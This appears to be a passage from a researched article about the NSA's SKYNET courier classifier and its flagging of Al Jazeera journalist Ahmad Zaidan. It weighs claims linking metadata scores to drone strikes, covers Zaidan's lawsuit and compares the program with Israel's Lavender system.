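Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one reporter who did use those roads. The NSA analysts devoted a slide of their preliminary findings to him. They wrote that the "highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore" was "PROB" Ahmed Zaidan, presumably meaning that the phone was probably his. The slide included his name, his photograph and an identification number from a terrorist watch list, and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera.

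The analysts scored 55 million selectors, and Zaidan's ranked first only among those that had visited two particular cities. They did not give his overall rank, and phones that never went to Lahore could have scored higher. Later accounts often omit the travel condition. CASTAC's *Killer Robots*, a blog post about algorithms in warfare, presented Zaidan as the top-scoring target of all, and Robbins, arguing the other side, also took him for the person with the highest probability of being a courier.

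### What the NSA already believed about him

The words "member of al-Qaeda" must have come from another source, because a random forest produces a score. The number on the slide is from the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a US government database of more than a million names that the intelligence agencies share. The Intercept inferred that the government had a file on Zaidan before SKYNET picked out his phone. If so, the classifier did not create the suspicion against him, though its score may have seemed to confirm it.

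Nobody has shown what the earlier suspicion was based on. The deck contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. US agencies had been wrong about Al Jazeera before. The US government held Al Jazeera cameraman Sami al-Hajj at Guantánamo Bay for six years and released him without charge. The CIA also believed a contractor who said he could decode secret al-Qaeda messages in the channel's broadcasts, and his claims reportedly led President George W. Bush to ground several transatlantic flights in December 2003.

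Zaidan had contacts that would interest an intelligence agency. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person more than once, written a book about him in Arabic and covered the wedding of one of his sons. In 2002, a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice, and in 2004 somebody left another tape at his office gate. In December 2011, six months before the date on the courier deck, Al Jazeera broadcast his documentary about bin Laden's years in Pakistan and Afghanistan. He had interviewed Taliban fighters, officials and other journalists for it.

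Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Muslim Brotherhood, and called it absurd to infer membership from a journalist's call logs or sources. Peter Bergen, CNN's national security analyst, had known him for more than a decade and called him "a first class journalist". Bergen, who had himself interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said that any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect by the standard applied to Zaidan.

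Letters that US forces took from bin Laden's house fit this account. In August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for the documentary and suggest that he broadcast it on the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He wanted them to make any further suggestions indirectly and stay out of the details. He would have had less need for such tact if he could give Zaidan orders. The letters don't rule out membership, but they read like instructions for handling a useful outsider.

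Bin Laden also thought Zaidan might lead the Americans to him. In May 2010 he warned that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting.

### Was flagging him a mistake?

Critics saw an obvious failure because a program for catching terrorists had picked a well-known journalist. Ars Technica called the result bizarre and objected that the NSA had presented it as a success. Robbins replied that the classifier was meant to find couriers, not terrorists in general. Zaidan regularly travelled to meet al-Qaeda members and carried messages from them, so a courier detector ought to pick him. On this view, the critics' main example of failure was "a pretty striking success story".

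The two sides were judging the result by different standards. If the aim was to find phones that behaved like couriers' phones, Zaidan's result was correct. But this standard is too easy to meet, because the score itself measures similar behaviour. Every phone near the top would count as correct, including that of a lorry driver who had never met anyone from al-Qaeda.

Robbins used a stricter standard, asking whether the person had close links to al-Qaeda and might be carrying useful intelligence. Zaidan meets it, and bin Laden's worries suggest that watching him could have been productive. It is more doubtful that he was a courier in the ordinary sense. The man with the half-covered face delivered bin Laden's message on the tape, while Zaidan received it and decided with his editors what to broadcast.

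If the aim was to find members of al-Qaeda, Zaidan was a false alarm, unless the government has unpublished evidence that he was one. The classifier could not distinguish a journalist from a courier because it used only features of outgoing phone activity, and a journalist arranging an interview may travel and call much as a courier does.

The next slide lists the 21 selectors in the top 500 that the NSA had already tasked. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, the ISI, and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist". Pakistani intelligence officers and Sikh militants are unlikely couriers for bin Laden. Their presence supports both Robbins's view that the forest found people of interest to an intelligence agency and the critics' view that a high score was weak evidence of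 which side a person was on.

Zaidan's phone was therefore a reasonable lead for an analyst, but its score was nearly worthless as evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda. Robbins explicitly left aside whether agencies should track journalists at all, which was a large part of Zaidan's complaint. Zaidan said that even a hint of surveillance interferes with reporters' freedom to contact the people they write about.

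### "We kill people based on metadata"

Many accounts connect SKYNET with killing by quoting Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009. The remark comes from his April 2014 debate with David Cole, a Georgetown law professor, at Johns Hopkins University. Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, as saying that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* notes that Hayden was responding to this quotation.

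Hayden agreed with it. "We kill people based on metadata," he said, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." In *Ex-NSA Chief*, ABC News took "this metadata" to mean the records of Americans' phone calls. Hayden then said the NSA kept those records in a "lockbox", which it could open only under strict limits.

The Intercept quoted only the first sentence of Hayden's remark in its article on Zaidan, and CASTAC did the same. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025), a study of the political economy of computer-assisted killing, used that sentence alone as an epigraph. The omission is fairly minor, because in the second sentence Hayden was reassuring Americans about their own records. He did not take back his admission that the government used other metadata to kill people.

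The remark is still poor evidence about SKYNET. Hayden made it a year before the program became public and didn't mention it. He had left government in 2009, three years before the date on the courier deck. He also did not explain how metadata had contributed to the killings, and it could have done so in at least three ways:

- **Locating a known target.** Officials have already put a person on the kill list, the informal name for the US government's list of people approved for capture or lethal attack. Metadata shows where that person's phone is.
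- **Helping to nominate a person.** Metadata draws attention to somebody, or adds to the file that officials read when they decide whether to put him on the list.
- **Signature strikes.** The attackers choose people by their behaviour, without knowing who they are.

The evidence is strongest for the use of metadata to locate people. Fitzgerald describes how Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst at Bagram Airbase in Afghanistan in 2013, supported a system that used equipment on drones to find the phones of people on the kill list. Hale later went to prison for leaking documents about the drone program. Errors arose when the phone belonged to somebody else. One source told The Intercept that analysts sometimes learned months or years later that they had been following the phone of the target's mother.

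According to a leaked Pentagon report that Fitzgerald cites, nearly 90% of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. That figure doesn't measure how often the phone tracking failed, because a strike on the right person can also kill the people around him.

The courier classifier, by contrast, looked for unknown people, so its scores could not locate somebody whom officials had already chosen to kill. Signature strikes also rely on patterns of behaviour, but the classifier doesn't fit them well because the analysts were trying to identify the phones' users, as the slide about Zaidan shows. If the scores contributed to killing, they most likely did so by helping to nominate people.

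### The claim that SKYNET killed thousands

The Ars Technica headline said the program "may be killing thousands of innocent people". E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, an excerpt from a book on remote warfare, went further and stated that computers already decide who lives and dies in many Pakistani and Yemeni communities.

The death toll makes the headline implausible. Robbins reported estimates that US drone strikes in Pakistan had killed between 1,000 and perhaps 4,000 people over about a decade, including militants. The strikes were most frequent in 2010, two years before the courier analysts announced their preliminary results. For SKYNET to have killed thousands of innocent people, it would have to account for most of the deaths, including many that predate any sign of the program. The false alarm rates imply thousands of wrongly flagged selectors, but they are not evidence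 of what happened to the owners.

Robbins found "zero evidence" that the classifier had contributed to a kill list. Neither SKYNET deck mentions a strike. The courier deck describes an unfinished experiment, and the courier models were one tool among many in a system where analysts reviewed the results by hand. Robbins agreed that a kill list based on the classifier alone would be terrible, but thought the NSA could not be stupid enough to make one, an argument that relies only on the agency's good sense.

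Robbins also argued that killing couriers would make no sense, because "you don't blow up your leads". The hunt for bin Laden supports this. The CIA followed his courier to the house in Abbottabad, and US forces killed the courier only when they raided it. But the same case shows that a courier can stop being useful as a lead. An agency might also strike when a courier reaches the person he serves, and tracking him would then have helped cause deaths, possibly including his own. Robbins's argument makes it unlikely that a high score led directly to a missile strike, but a score could still have contributed early in a longer investigation that ended in one.

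In its 2016 analysis, Just Security also doubted that SKYNET chose targets by itself. If officials had simply accepted the program's choices, it said, the legal problems would have been nearly the same as with an autonomous weapon, even with humans formally in charge. It considered it much more likely that analysts, drone operators and commanders used metadata analysis as one of several sources, as they had in Afghanistan. On this view, there is no particular reason to treat a computer's score differently from an informant's tip under the laws of war. Either can be wrong, and the important question is how much weight people give it.

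Errors can still build up in such a process, because each person relies on judgments that others made earlier. Suppose that 10% of the phones on a list belong to couriers, the best case in the earlier estimates. An official reads that one phone's owner has made suspicious trips and met a suspect. If he treats these as two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as common among couriers as among the others on the list, the chance that the man is a courier appears to rise from 10% to 53%, and then to 92%. But the trips may be why the forest flagged the phone, and the meeting may mean only that two phones used the same busy cell tower. If both are true, the chance is still not much above 10%.

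On the slide about Zaidan, the analysts wrote "PROB" before his name because they weren't certain whose phone it was. They didn't mark "member of al-Qaeda" as uncertain, although that claim was more contentious.

Just Security pointed out that the law on doubtful cases is disputed. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, no such legal presumption exists, and commanders should decide in good faith on the information they have. If most of that information comes from tools for finding enemies, and few tools exist for confirming that someone is a civilian, even an honest commander may underestimate the doubt about a person's status.

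Under the laws of war, civilians lose protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities, a test that depends largely on what they do. Just Security warned that metadata analysis could replace this test with one based on whom a person knows. Belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself to make someone a lawful target, and resembling its members is even weaker grounds for attack.

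### How a possibility became a fact

Some academic work now treats the link between SKYNET and drone strikes as established. Yee, citing a 2020 article by the political scientist John Emery, says that the US military used the SKYNET algorithm to conduct CIA drone strikes in Pakistan. In his earlier dissertation, *War by Algorithm* (2019), Emery had called SKYNET a joint NSA and CIA operation "over Yemen and Pakistan" that supplied the metadata on which drone strikes were based.

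The dissertation gives no separate source for that sentence. The account of the program that follows it cites the Ars Technica article, and cites an Intercept article for "Find-Fix-Finish", a military term for locating and killing a target. Emery's 2020 article lists both among its references. The Ars Technica article relied on the leaked decks, and its headline said only that SKYNET "may" be killing people. Yee's statement therefore adds no independent evidence of strikes.

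Neither NSA deck details an assassination campaign, although CASTAC's blog post, from the same research by Emery, says that an NSA presentation "detailed the secret assassination campaign". The courier experiment also could not have covered people living in Yemen, because it included only phones seen in Pakistan.

### Zaidan's lawsuit

In March 2017, Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued President Donald Trump and several agencies and officials, claiming that the government had put both men on its kill list. Zaidan argued that he was on the list because SKYNET had wrongly classified him as a terrorist based on his work.

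The government moved to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Zaidan could not rely on a supposedly classified document, even one that anybody could read online. The judge, Rosemary Collyer, rejected that argument in *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018) but agreed with the government that he had not plausibly connected SKYNET with the kill list. As Courthouse News reported, she called his conclusion "mere speculation presented as a fact". To accept it, she would have had to find it plausible that everybody on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists was also on the kill list. Zaidan had not named anyone from such a list whom the United States had attacked or tried to attack.

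Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown a real or imminent injury that would entitle him to sue. He did not appeal. The ruling is fair on the public evidence, but it doesn't establish that no link existed, because Collyer was deciding whether his complaint made one plausible. He lost before he could ask the government for its records.

Kareem said that five strikes had narrowly missed him, so Collyer let his constitutional claims go ahead. But in September 2019 she dismissed them to protect state secrets. The D.C. Circuit held in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021).

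### SKYNET and Lavender

Recent writers have placed American metadata analysis in the same history as Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. Yee discusses SKYNET and Lavender as examples of automated counterterrorism, and Fitzgerald traces a development from US drone targeting to Israel's use of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) explains that Lavender combines call and message patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. Fitzgerald quotes press reports in which Israeli intelligence sources said that Lavender was trained on data about known militants and rated almost everybody in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that one analyst spent about 20 seconds checking each target. The SKYNET decks support the technical comparison, since the courier classifier was also trained on a few known cases and used to score a large population, but they don't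 support a comparison of how the scores were used. Lavender's users have described choosing people to bomb from its ratings, while nobody who worked on SKYNET has publicly described doing so.
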